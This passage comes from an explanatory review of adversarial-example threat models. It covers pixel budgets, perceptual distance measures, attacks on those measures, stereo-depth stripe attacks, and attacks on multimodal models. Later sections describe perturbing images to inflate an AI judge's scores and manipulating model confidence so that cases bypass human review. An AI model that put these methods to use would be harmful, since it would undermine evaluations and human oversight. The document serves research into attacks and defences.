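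MNIST budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 are far larger than those for photographs, so these percentages don't carry over to photographs, but the same problem can arise there. Tramèr and colleagues cite a perturbation of 16/255 that makes a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is also an ImageNet class. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, Bartoldson and colleagues found attacked images that no longer fit their labels, and their preliminary results suggest that the attacks used in training also produce some such images.

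Robustness benchmarks score every image within the perturbation budget against its original label, even if the change makes people see a different class. If the model's prediction changes to match what people see, the benchmark counts it as an error, which lowers the robustness score. In an invariance-based example, the model keeps its original prediction when people see a new class, and the benchmark counts this as correct, which raises the score.

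### Which faults can a smaller budget cure?

A small enough ε can exclude every change that would make people label an image differently, and an even smaller ε can exclude every visible change. But the limit must then suit the most sensitive case, such as a plain mid-grey area, so it also excludes many changes that nobody would see in shadow or texture.

Increasing ε to include more harmless changes also admits harmful ones, and reducing it only excludes more changes. An L-infinity budget would have to be 1 to include the one-pixel shift of the black and white edge, and at 1 an attacker could replace the picture with any other. An L2 budget would have to be 9.8, but Sharif and colleagues misled many people with changes at an L2 distance of 6.

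Tramèr and colleagues show the same conflict with a photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple gives an L2 distance of 19, and so does adding some random noise. A model should change its answer for the pineapple but not for the noise, yet any L2 limit either allows both changes or excludes both. They call the noise imperceptible, which seems doubtful because at 224 by 224 pixels it would change each value by about 12 levels on average, but the example only requires that people still see a goldfinch.

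Both changes start from the same photograph, so letting ε vary from image to image would not solve this. Each image would have to be closer to every image with the same label than to any image with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance with this property is as hard as classifying images perfectly. With such a distance and one labelled example of each class, anyone could classify every new image correctly by choosing the nearest example. An imperfect distance could still match human judgement much better than L2 or L-infinity.

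## Do other distance measures track perception better?

In most experiments, some measures match people's judgements better than L2 and L-infinity do, but an attacker can exploit the weaknesses of each of these alternatives. The main ones compare patches of the two images, their colours, or the features a neural network extracts from them.

### Structural similarity

The structural similarity index (SSIM), published in 2004, compares matching patches of two images by brightness, contrast and pattern, then averages the scores over the picture. For a patch x of the original and the same patch y of the altered image,

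SSIM(x, y) = (2·μₓ·μ_y + C₁)(2·σ_xy + C₂) / ((μₓ² + μ_y² + C₁)(σₓ² + σ_y² + C₂))

Here μ is a patch's mean brightness and σ² its variance. The covariance σ_xy is high when the two patches are light and dark in the same places. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the fraction stable, usually about 6.5 and 58.5 on the 0–255 scale. Identical patches score 1.

Suppose an attacker either brightens every pixel in a patch by eight levels or randomly raises or lowers each pixel's brightness by eight levels. Both changes have the same L2 and L-infinity norms.

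| Patch | Standard deviation | SSIM, even brightening | SSIM, random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0.997 | 0.48 |
| Lightly textured | 20 | 0.997 | 0.93 |
| Heavily textured | 60 | 0.997 | 0.99 |

SSIM thus corrects two faults of the norms by penalizing noise more than an even change, and noise on a plain surface more than noise in texture. But it still compares pixels in the same positions, so a small shift of the whole picture can lower the score a lot.

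### Perceptual colour distance

CIELAB describes a colour by its lightness L and two values, a and b, for its position between green and red and between blue and yellow. The simplest colour distance between two pixels is

ΔE = √((ΔL)² + (Δa)² + (Δb)²)

An attacker can limit the total perceptual colour distance between matching pixels instead of the changes in red, green and blue. This measure accounts for people's unequal sensitivity to the three colours, but not for how the changes are arranged across the image, because it compares each pixel only with the pixel at the same position in the other image.

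### Learned perceptual distance

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), which Richard Zhang and four co-authors introduced in 2018, runs both images through an image classifier and compares its internal features. At each position in a layer, the classifier produces a list of feature values. LPIPS scales this list to length 1, so (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). If the altered image gives (4, 3) at that position, its scaled list is (0.8, 0.6), and the squared distance between the two is 0.08. If it gives (6, 8), the distance is zero. Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, write the whole measure as

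d(x, y) = Σₗ (1 / (Hₗ·Wₗ)) · Σᵢⱼ ‖wₗ ⊙ (x̂ᵢⱼ − ŷᵢⱼ)‖₂²

The inner sum runs over the positions in layer l, which is Hₗ high and Wₗ wide, and x̂ and ŷ are the scaled lists. The symbol ⊙ means that each feature is multiplied by its own weight.

The weights come from an experiment in which people saw an image patch and two distorted versions, then chose the version closer to the original. LPIPS scores 69% to 70% at predicting these choices, depending on the network, while L2 and SSIM both score about 63%. People score only 73.9%, because they often disagree with one another, so LPIPS closes more than half of the gap between L2 and people. However, many of the distortions, such as blur and poor colourisation, were easy to see, and ranking two visible distortions is a different task from detecting a faint one.

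### The perceptual threat model

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, propose a threat model that allows every change people cannot see. If d* is the true perceptual distance and ε* the threshold of visibility, the attacker may change an image x to any x′ with d*(x, x′) ≤ ε*. Nobody can calculate d*, so they replace it with a version of LPIPS that omits the learned weights and takes the square root of the sum.

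Their first attack, Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD), adapts PGD to this distance. Each step solves

maximise ∇L · δ subject to ‖Jδ‖₂ ≤ η

where η is the step size and J is the table of rates at which each feature changes with each pixel value. The best step points along (JᵀJ)⁻¹∇L. Suppose the features respond twice as strongly to one pixel as to another, while the loss responds equally to both. The step then changes the second pixel four times as much, because changes there add less to the distance. For an ImageNet photograph, JᵀJ would have about 23 billion entries, so PPGD only approximates this step.

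The second attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), uses a penalty, much as Carlini and Wagner do. It maximises

margin loss − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

The penalty is zero while the image stays within the budget. LPA starts with λ = 0.01 and multiplies it by ten whenever a search ends outside the budget, trying up to five values. If the final image is still outside, LPA moves it back in.

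### How often did people notice each attack?

Laidlaw and colleagues tested these attacks and five others on 100 ImageNet classes. The others included one that alters the values stored in a JPEG file, one that slightly warps the picture (StAdv), and one that shifts its colours (ReColorAdv). Online participants saw an original photograph and an altered one in random order, for a second each, with a quarter-second blank screen between them. They then said whether the two were the same or different. The researchers collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. The table shows how often participants answered "different" at three strengths of each attack.

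| Attack and budgets | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity: 2, 4 and 8 levels | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2: 2.4, 4.7 and 9.4 | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| JPEG | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| Warping | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Recolouring | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD: LPIPS 0.25, 0.5 and 1 | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA: LPIPS 0.25, 0.5 and 1 | 14% | 27% | 45% |

Participants also called 4.1% of identical pairs different. They therefore noticed few of the changes at the usual ImageNet budget of 4 levels. Redgrave and Czajka's participants detected far more at the same budget, but under easier conditions.

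For each attack and strength, Laidlaw and colleagues compared the average LPIPS distance with the share of pairs that people called different. With AlexNet as the feature network, the correlation was 0.94. Even features from an untrained network correlated better with people's answers than L2 distance did.

The correlation of 0.94 is between averages that each cover roughly 130 pairs, so it doesn't mean that LPIPS can predict whether people will notice a particular change. Testing every attack at three strengths also raises the correlation for any measure, since stronger attacks are both farther from the original and easier to see. At the same LPIPS budget of 0.5, participants noticed LPA three times as often as PPGD, although PPGD may not have used its full budget.

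### Defences trained on LPIPS

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained classifiers on a faster version of LPA and called this defence perceptual adversarial training (PAT). They tested these classifiers at the medium strengths on the five other attacks, which PAT had not used in training. The table shows accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes. "All five" is the share of images classified correctly under all five attacks.

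| Attack | Trained on L-infinity | Trained on L2 | PAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 75.3% | 72.6% |
| L-infinity | 55.7% | 46.1% | 45.0% |
| L2 | 3.7% | 41.0% | 37.7% |
| JPEG | 10.8% | 56.6% | 53.0% |
| Warping | 4.6% | 22.8% | 51.3% |
| Recolouring | 37.5% | 31.2% | 45.1% |
| All five | 0.5% | 12.3% | 32.5% |
| LPA | 0.0% | 0.5% | 2.4% |

PAT's advantage is mostly against warping and recolouring attacks. These attacks make large pixel changes that are fairly small in LPIPS, so a modest LPIPS limit covers them. An L2 or L-infinity limit would have to be huge to cover them, and training with it would perform poorly.

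On CIFAR-10, the best PAT model withstood all of the L-infinity, L2, warping and recolouring attacks on 27.8% of images. A model trained on whichever of these attacks was worst for each image withstood them all on 21.4%, and took about four times as long to train. But the PAT model classified only 71.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 84.0% for the other model. PAT is a poor choice for a defender who expects only L-infinity attacks, because the PAT model scored 28.7% under those attacks, while a model trained on them scored 49.0%.

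LPA still defeated nearly every defence. It left the best CIFAR-10 model with 9.8% accuracy and the best ImageNet model with 2.4%, at a perturbation budget where participants noticed 27% of its changes.

### Why do studies reach opposite verdicts?

Other evidence is much less favourable to these measures. Sharif and colleagues give an example of photographs of different animals with an SSIM of 0.89, although a high SSIM is supposed to mean that two images look alike. When Sen and colleagues compared just-noticeable changes in different directions, SSIM and distances between network features were less consistent than L-infinity.

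The results disagree partly because the experiments test measures differently. Sen and colleagues' ratios depend only on the two most extreme directions, so one badly measured direction can ruin the result. The correlation that Laidlaw and colleagues report can stay high even if a measure fails on a few kinds of change.

How well a measure tracks perception also depends on which changes are tested. Some of Sen and colleagues' patterns alter a single colour value, whereas none of the attacks in Laidlaw and colleagues' study targets just one pixel. SSIM commonly uses patches of 11 by 11 pixels, so in a picture of 299 by 299 pixels one pixel affects at most 121 of about 83,500 patches. Even if the scores of all those patches fell to zero, the average would fall by only about 0.001. L2 and LPIPS also add up or average effects over the whole picture, so a single conspicuous dot counts for little.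 L-infinity counts only the largest change, so it handles the dot better.

Sen and colleagues also let participants flick back to the original as often as they liked, while Laidlaw and colleagues gave participants one second per image. LPIPS could plausibly rank common attacks well in a quick comparison but still be poor at predicting when a change in an unusual direction becomes visible. Because attackers can choose that direction, worst-case performance is more relevant to a security guarantee, while average performance is more useful for comparing existing attacks.

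### Attacks on the measures themselves

LPIPS relies on a neural network, so it is vulnerable to adversarial examples. Kettunen and colleagues showed that an attacker can make LPIPS assign a large distance to images that look alike, or a small distance to images that look different.

In their first attack, they measured the LPIPS distance between a photograph and a slightly noisy copy. They then searched within that distance of the photograph for an image as close as possible to a completely different one. The results looked very different from the original, and their L2 distance from it was about 16 times that of the noisy copy. In the second attack, they kept the L2 distance small and raised the LPIPS distance as far as they could. With a network called VGG, the LPIPS distance rose to 3.1 times the average between unrelated photographs, although the image had hardly changed.

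The first result is the more serious problem for a threat model, because it means a small LPIPS budget allows obvious changes. LPA doesn't usually find images with such changes, since its objective doesn't reward visible changes and it stops once the classifier is wrong by a large enough margin or its search ends. But the budget gives no protection against an attacker who searches for them.

Kettunen and colleagues traced the problem to how unevenly LPIPS responds to different changes. Its squared distance grew about 112 million times faster in the most sensitive direction than in the least sensitive one, so a change in the least sensitive direction would need to be roughly 10,000 times as large to give the same distance. People's sensitivity also varies by direction, but in Sen and colleagues' tests the just-noticeable L2 distances differed by factors of only 90 to 143.

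*Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) compared several measures on 12,227 sets of images, each with an original and two distorted versions. All the participants had agreed on which version in each set was closer to the original. The researchers altered that version until the measure rated the other one as closer. PGD could change each pixel value by at most about four levels, while the one-pixel attack could change a single pixel by any amount. The table shows how often each measure matched people's judgments.

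| Measure | No attack | PGD | One-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 79.7% | 60.5% | 45.2% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 37.5% | 66.2% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 92.4% | 20.4% | 16.7% |
| LPIPS with VGG | 89.8% | 10.5% | 30.8% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 72.4% | 30.6% |

LPIPS agreed with people most often before the attack and was among the worst afterwards. But DISTS, which compares texture as well as structure in a network's features, was nearly as accurate as LPIPS and resisted PGD better than L2 did. Ghildyal and Liu judged by eye that the changes were imperceptible, which is less convincing for the one-pixel attack because the patches were only 64 by 64 pixels.

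### Robust and certified versions

Kettunen and colleagues made LPIPS harder to fool by averaging it over many random shifts, flips, colour changes and reductions in size. In the first attack, their version, E-LPIPS, cut the L2 distance from 16 times that of the noisy copy to 3 times, even though the attacker knew about the averaging. It predicted people's choices about as well as LPIPS did.

Adversarial training is another option. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) altered one of the distorted images at each step while fitting the measure to people's choices. On distortions produced by neural networks, an L-infinity attack of 8 levels reduced agreement with people from 83.5% to 70.0% for LPIPS and from 83.0% to 75.2% for R-LPIPS.

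Ghazanfari and colleagues also ran PPGD and LPA with R-LPIPS in place of LPIPS. At a budget of 0.5, this version of LPA reduced the accuracy of two CIFAR-10 models trained with PAT to 0.0% and 0.2%. This suggests that PAT protects mainly against changes that are small in the measure used for training. But R-LPIPS gives much smaller distances than LPIPS for the same images, so the same budget may allow more visible changes. The researchers report no experiment with participants to check this.

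*R-LPIPS* treats an LPIPS distance above 0.5 as visible, citing Laidlaw and colleagues. But when that study limited the distance to 0.5, participants noticed only 9% of PPGD's changes and 27% of LPA's. The two papers may also measure distance on different scales, because the formula in *R-LPIPS* squares it.

Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, give a mathematical guarantee. They trained a network to imitate DreamSim, a newer measure that combines the features of three vision models, while designing each layer so that the output can never move farther than the input. If x₁ changes by δ, its measured distance from any image x₂ satisfies

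|d(x₁ + δ, x₂) − d(x₁, x₂)| ≤ ‖δ‖₂

The guarantee also covers choosing which of two images is closer to a reference image. The choice cannot change as long as the L2 size of δ is below the difference between the two images' distances from the reference, divided by the distance between the two images' features. If the distances from the reference are 0.2 and 0.3 and the features are 0.5 apart, the choice stays the same for any δ with an L2 size below 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

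This inequality prevents a small L2 change from causing a large jump in the measure, but the measure can still assign a small distance to images that look different. Even a useless measure that gave every pair of images a distance of zero would satisfy the inequality. The proof also relies on L2 distance, which perceptual distances were meant to replace.

Better feature networks may help more than training on human choices. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) found that adversarially trained versions of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, outperformed R-LPIPS and LipSim without being trained on human choices. With that training, they matched people's choices about as well as DreamSim and also resisted attacks.

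### What is lost without Lp norms?

Projection is slower and less reliable with an LPIPS budget, which has no simple projection formula as an L2 budget does. Laidlaw and colleagues tried two approximations. One searches along the straight line to the original image, and the other uses Newton's method to find a nearby image within the budget. On the same PAT model and budget, PPGD left accuracy at 45.2% with the line search and 28.7% with Newton's method. An evaluator who used only the line search would have overestimated the model's robustness by at least 16 points.

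Proofs also become weaker. The *LipSim* paper notes that earlier certified measures had very loose bounds, partly because perceptual distances generally violate the triangle inequality. Under that rule, the distance between two images is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third.

Results also become harder to compare. An L-infinity distance of 8/255 means the same thing in every paper that scales pixels from 0 to 1. An LPIPS distance depends on the network, its layers, any learned weights, and whether the formula takes a square root. Laidlaw and colleagues found that AlexNet tends to give distances about twice as large as ResNet-50 does. If LPIPS is computed with each classifier's own features, a limit of 0.5 allows a different set of images for each classifier. Using AlexNet for all of them solves this, but then any errors in AlexNet's distances affect every result.

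### Intermediate and capped norms

Recent work has tried to improve perturbations while still using Lp norms. Duhme and colleagues found the best balance of sparsity and smoothness at p between 1.3 and 1.5. They measured smoothness partly by blurring each perturbation and seeing how much it changed. Smoothness stopped improving at a p of about 1.4, while sparsity fell most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8. The best value was about 1.3 for convolutional networks and usually 1.4 to 1.5 for transformers. It also tended to be higher for adversarially trained models.

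A norm chosen this way would change with the model under attack, even though human eyesight doesn't depend on the model. No value of p can account for how the changes are arranged in the image either, as Sen and colleagues' cat photograph showed.

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, combined two norms. An L1 budget alone lets an attacker make a few very large changes, so they added a cap c on each one:

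‖δ‖₁ ≤ B and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ c

They ran three attacks on six combinations of dataset and undefended model. In all 18 cases, a cap of 32 levels or less preserved at least 95% of the attack's original success rate. At the tightest caps that met this threshold, the median attack kept 97% of its success while its largest change shrank by 80%.

With B = 20, for example, one attack fooled a ResNet-50 on 89.0% of ImageNet photographs without a cap and 85.0% with a cap of 4 levels. The cap also lowered the median LPIPS distance by 68% and DISTS by 62%. Shirian and colleagues say these reductions don't show that the changes are invisible to people.

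The attacker has to stay within the cap throughout the search. When the researchers instead clipped finished perturbations to the cap on CIFAR-10, one attack's success rate fell to 3.8%, compared with 91.9% when it could redistribute the changes during the search. Unlike LPIPS, the combined limit has an exact projection. The attacker reduces the size of every change by the same amount, stopping at zero, then applies the cap and the pixel limits. A simple search finds the reduction that meets the L1 budget.

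The high success rates are less surprising given how small the perturbations are in other norms. With B = 20 and a cap of 4/255, the squared L2 norm is at most 20 × 4/255, so the L2 norm is at most 0.56. Every such perturbation is therefore within the usual ImageNet budgets for both L-infinity and L2, where undefended models were already known to fail. The attacks needed larger changes on some adversarially trained models, and one attack could not keep 95% of its success against an L-infinity-trained model under any cap tested.

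### Reporting several measures together

No single measure is reliable enough to replace the others, but researchers can report several and include familiar edits for comparison. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) does this for attacks on four models that answer questions about images, with an L-infinity budget of 8 levels. Lower LPIPS and higher SSIM mean greater similarity.

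| Change to the image | Mean LPIPS | Mean SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Light JPEG compression | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Cropping by two pixels and resizing | 0.074 | 0.696 |

The attack and the crop have similar LPIPS distances, but the attack is much milder by SSIM. The crop scores poorly on SSIM because the resized picture no longer lines up with the original. The attack's average SSIM of 0.89 is the same as the score for Sharif and colleagues' photographs of different animals, so the same SSIM can result from either a small change or a different subject.

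LPIPS distance also varied widely between images under the same 8-level limit, reaching as high as 0.385, almost six times the mean. Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe the perturbation as small but say that close inspection reveals it in a minority of images.

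## How well does this threat model match real attackers?

Even a distance measure that matched human vision perfectly would describe real attacks only if attackers needed to hide their changes. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product, service or system whose attackers would need to change a given image indistinguishably, and found no compelling example. White-box access is also uncommon outside research, although anyone can get it with open-weight models.

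### What do attackers have to preserve?

More than fifty papers on defences used what Gilmer and colleagues call the standard rules, under which the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and has to cause an error without changing the image by more than a set Lp distance. Gilmer and colleagues instead classify attackers by whether they choose the starting input and by what the final input still has to do.

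| Class | Does the attacker choose the starting input? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | no | none found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | no | streaming a pay-per-view boxing match without triggering a copyright detector |
| Non-suspicious input | yes | a banned person in disguise passing face-recognition cameras and guards |
| Content-constrained input | yes | a spam email that must still deliver its advertisement |
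| Unconstrained input | yes | unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

People who watch an illegal stream of a fight will accept a cropped picture, so the attacker doesn't need to make the change imperceptible. When a spammer writes a message from scratch, there is no original to measure a distance from.

Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety often helps an attacker, because it makes an attack easier to deny and may delay its discovery. But if an invisible change fails, the attacker can make a visible one or start from another image.

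They also examined the scenarios that defence papers used as motivation. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. An altered cheque might make a bank's software read a larger amount, but a teller who checks the image would see the mismatch. An impostor at a guarded checkpoint would prefer a disguise that fools both the guard and the camera.

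The standard rules even allow a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images and hopes that the model mislabels one. Defences often make this easier because they lower accuracy on unaltered images. In Bunzel's comparison, the best CIFAR-10 model defended at L-infinity 8/255 mislabels 6.4% of unaltered images, against 0.5% for the best undefended classifier. An attacker would need about 16 attempts on average to find an error in the defended model and 200 in the undefended one.

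Goodfellow, a co-author, gives a different view within the same paper. He thinks that the number of errors often matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and that defenders should consider how often they expect attacks. Suppose attackers supply a share q of the images, and the undefended model fails on all of those. Bunzel's defended model has a robust accuracy of 75.28%, so it is more accurate overall when

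93.6 × (1 − q) + 75.28 × q > 99.5 × (1 − q)

This requires q to exceed about 7.3%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison of other models, where the threshold is 7.1%. Both thresholds are based on the assumptions that all errors are equally bad and that attackers stay within the budget.

Gilmer and colleagues tested the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, then the best defence under the standard rules, against attacks that ignored the budget. They first altered only background pixels, defined as those more than two pixels from any bright part of the digit. The digits kept their content, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. In another test, they drew a line across each digit at a random angle, which caused an error after a median of six queries and required no access to the weights. Both changes were far outside the network's L-infinity budget of 0.3, so they do not contradict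 its claimed robustness.

### Why study small changes without an attacker?

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues gave two reasons to study adversarial examples even when there is no real attacker. One is to test the worst case, because a system that someone can't make fail on purpose is unlikely to fail by chance. The other is to compare models with people. Models match or outperform people on some ordinary tests, yet small perturbations can reduce the models' accuracy to that of random guessing or below.

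Gilmer and colleagues describe another reason for studying small Lp changes, which motivated the 2014 paper with the panda. Testing a model on new inputs normally requires someone to label them, but an image very close to a labelled one should have the same label. Goodfellow and his co-authors intended small Lp changes as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solutions would also work elsewhere. By 2018, the best defences mostly trained directly on the Lp problem and did not seem to carry over to other threat models.

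These reasons place different demands on the distance measure.

| Purpose | What the budget should allow | Must the distance match perception? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop an attacker who has to hide the change | changes that people would miss | yes |
| Stop an attacker who does not | changes that the attacker can make | no |
| Test the worst case | disturbances that the system may meet | no |
| Compare models with people | changes that leave people's answers the same | only for claims about visibility |
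| Label new test images automatically | changes that preserve the label | no |

L2 and L-infinity distance can be poor choices for worst-case testing, even though such testing doesn't require them to match perception. Suppose a camera adds random noise with a standard deviation of two brightness levels to an ImageNet photograph. Nearly 7,000 of the 150,528 values would change by more than four levels, and the L2 distance would be about 3, so the noise would exceed both usual budgets. A model with high robust accuracy would probably still classify the photograph correctly, because random noise does much less damage than an adversarial perturbation of the same size, but its accuracy within either budget doesn't guarantee this.

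Bartoldson and colleagues found that people mislabel some attacked images, so a model that gave every image its original label would not be behaving like a person. Researchers comparing models with people therefore need to test people directly on the same images instead of assuming that they score 100%.

### Who has the weights?

Anyone can download an open-weight model and calculate its gradients. A model that runs on a phone or in a car is stored there, so someone with the device may be able to extract it. An attacker could also steal the weights from a company's servers, or train an imitation on the model's answers to many queries. An imitation gives exact gradients only for itself, so an attack computed on it works against the original only if it transfers.

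Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and asked each what outsiders could access in one of their projects.

| Access for outsiders | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Can see the model's outputs | 49.1% |
| Can submit inputs | 39.5% |
| Can access the model itself | 7.7% |
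| Meets the conditions for a black-box attack | 34.6% |
| Meets the conditions for a white-box attack | 4.1% |

The last figure represents about 11 people. A quarter of participants left at least one access question blank, so the true share could be somewhat higher. These figures also cover only the access that companies allow outsiders, not theft or misuse by employees.

The 4.1% may understate how much useful information attackers have, because 48.1% of participants said they fine-tune third-party models. If the original model is public, an attacker can use it as a surrogate closely related to the target. Grosse and colleagues do not report how many of the original models were public.

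The common black-box assumptions did not match practice well either. In eight of the 11 black-box attack papers Grosse and colleagues considered, the attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of participants reported a limit in that range. About 16% allowed fewer than 100 queries, and a similar share set no limit.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers use simple tactics. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and harms, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022, the system was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and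 a small sample of the others used tricks known for decades.

This evidence would tend to miss gradient attacks. A strong attack makes a detector confidently wrong, so the pages that left the system uncertain would not include it. The database contains only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, and a subtle perturbation is hard to notice. In their conference slides, Apruzzese and colleagues give the answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

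Later papers often repeat the conclusion without adding new evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on software that detects network intrusions, and *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) both cite Apruzzese and colleagues for it. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) offers better additional support. It reviews supposedly real-world cases, mostly from the public catalogue MITRE ATLAS, and finds that academics carried out some of the attacks without malice and that in some cases it was unclear who would want to do the same in real life.

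The effort required is a plausible explanation for the lack of gradient attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure the effort behind an attack in queries, which leaves out the attackers' time and skill.

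AI could make gradient-based attacks easier. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures how well AI systems can break published defences on their own. If they can do this cheaply, attackers will no longer need much expertise to use gradients, and evidence from 2022 will be a poor guide to what attackers do.

### Visible stripes and false distances

*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes an attack that anyone nearby could see. Sara Rampazzi's team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made an autonomous vehicle's perception system judge part of that vehicle to be closer than it was. The error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking.

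The attack works on stereo cameras, which estimate depth from two views of the same scene. Software finds each point in both images and measures its disparity, the difference between its horizontal positions. The distance is

Z = f × B / d

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the cameras and d is the disparity. If f is 1,000 pixels and B is 0.3 metres, an object with a disparity of 30 pixels is 10 metres away.

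Repeated stripes make the matching ambiguous because one stripe looks like the next. If the pattern repeats every 10 pixels, the software might match a point to the wrong stripe and measure a disparity of 40 or 20 pixels. It would then place the object at 7.5 or 15 metres.

The team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. The university's announcement doesn't include the attack's success rate. According to the announcement, ordinary objects such as striped fences can cause the same error even when nobody attacks. For conventional algorithms, the researchers developed defences that recognise repeated patterns and avoid choosing a false match. They modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns. They tested these defences in simulations and with a real vehicle.

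A pixel budget would exclude an attack that uses a visible pattern, even a small one. Suppose the pattern covers 1% of an ImageNet-sized picture and changes each value there by half its range. The L2 distance is about 19, nearly ten times the usual budget, and the L-infinity distance is about 32 times its usual budget.

However, attackers who are free to make large changes can still fail. *DepthVanish* (2025) tested a small patch with a simple repeated pattern at a distance of 7 metres, and the model estimated the distance as 7.1 metres. The paper attributes the failure to too little ambiguity within a small patch and proposes more structured patterns. The University of Florida team found that a small pattern can be enough if the attacker places it strategically.

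*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) searches for effective kinds of pattern instead of using gradients to set each pixel, and tests them with cameras on a ground vehicle. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) study an attack on depth estimation that uses scratches on the camera's lens and leaves the scene unchanged. The attacker can control the scratches but not the value of each pixel, which also depends on the light entering the lens.

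### When people look at the image

Subtlety matters more when people will see the image and could act on what they notice. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studies AI models that score the quality of generated images. A developer could add small perturbations to its generator's images to raise their scores and move the generator up a public leaderboard. Obvious noise would make the images worse and could expose the cheating.

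This case fits an L-infinity budget unusually well, because the attacker submits image files, can set every pixel, and wants the picture to keep its quality. But the attacker also supplies the original, which nobody else needs to see, so the altered picture only has to look good and arouse no suspicion, which is a weaker requirement than being indistinguishable from the original.

People can also be part of the system under attack. Some systems accept an AI model's answer when the model's confidence is high and refer the case to a person when confidence is low. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used white-box access to attack this confidence in four question-answering models, and required the answer to stay exactly the same.

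AUROC measures how well confidence separates right from wrong answers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Without an attack, the median AUROC across the confidence measures tested was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and dataset. An attacker who knew which answers were correct reduced the median to 0.09 or less.

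A real attacker would often not know the correct answers, so the researchers also tested one who used the model's original confidence as a guide. This attacker lowered high confidence and raised low confidence, which reduced AUROC to between 0.26 and 0.46 for the two measures tested, worse than chance. The attack was stronger when the attacker knew the correct answers.

An attacker may have less need to hide the change when raising the model's confidence in a wrong answer, because this keeps the image away from a human reviewer. Lowering the model's confidence in a correct answer sends the image to the reviewer, who may notice the perturbation.

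When a separate model judged the answers, its confidence scores stayed reliable if the attacker had no access to it. They became less reliable when the attacker could query it, and failed as badly as the first model's own scores when the attacker had the judge's gradients.

### Do pixel budgets survive in newer work?

Pixel budgets remain common in attacks on models that combine images and text. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, describe Lp limits as the typical way to keep a perturbation small or imperceptible. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) says that its L-infinity limit ensures imperceptibility, but the experiments with people do not support this claim for the usual budgets.

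This work assumes white-box access less often. Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues compared, 36 assumed black-box access, 16 assumed white-box access, 4 assumed something in between, and 9 tested several levels. Schwinn and colleagues link this change to proprietary language models, whose weights researchers often cannot obtain.

Budgets matter less for text than for images. A budget can represent a practical limit on the attacker, but it also makes a test meaningful, because an attacker who could change an image without limit would defeat almost any classifier. Automated attacks on language models often fail even without a limit, so evaluators have less need to impose one.

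For robots, researchers often replace the pixel budget with a limit on area. They test vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements, by adding a printed patch to the scene. In a digital simulation of such a patch, the altered image is

x′ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ p

where p contains the patch's pixel values and M is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. The attacker can choose any valid colour inside the patch but cannot change anything outside it.

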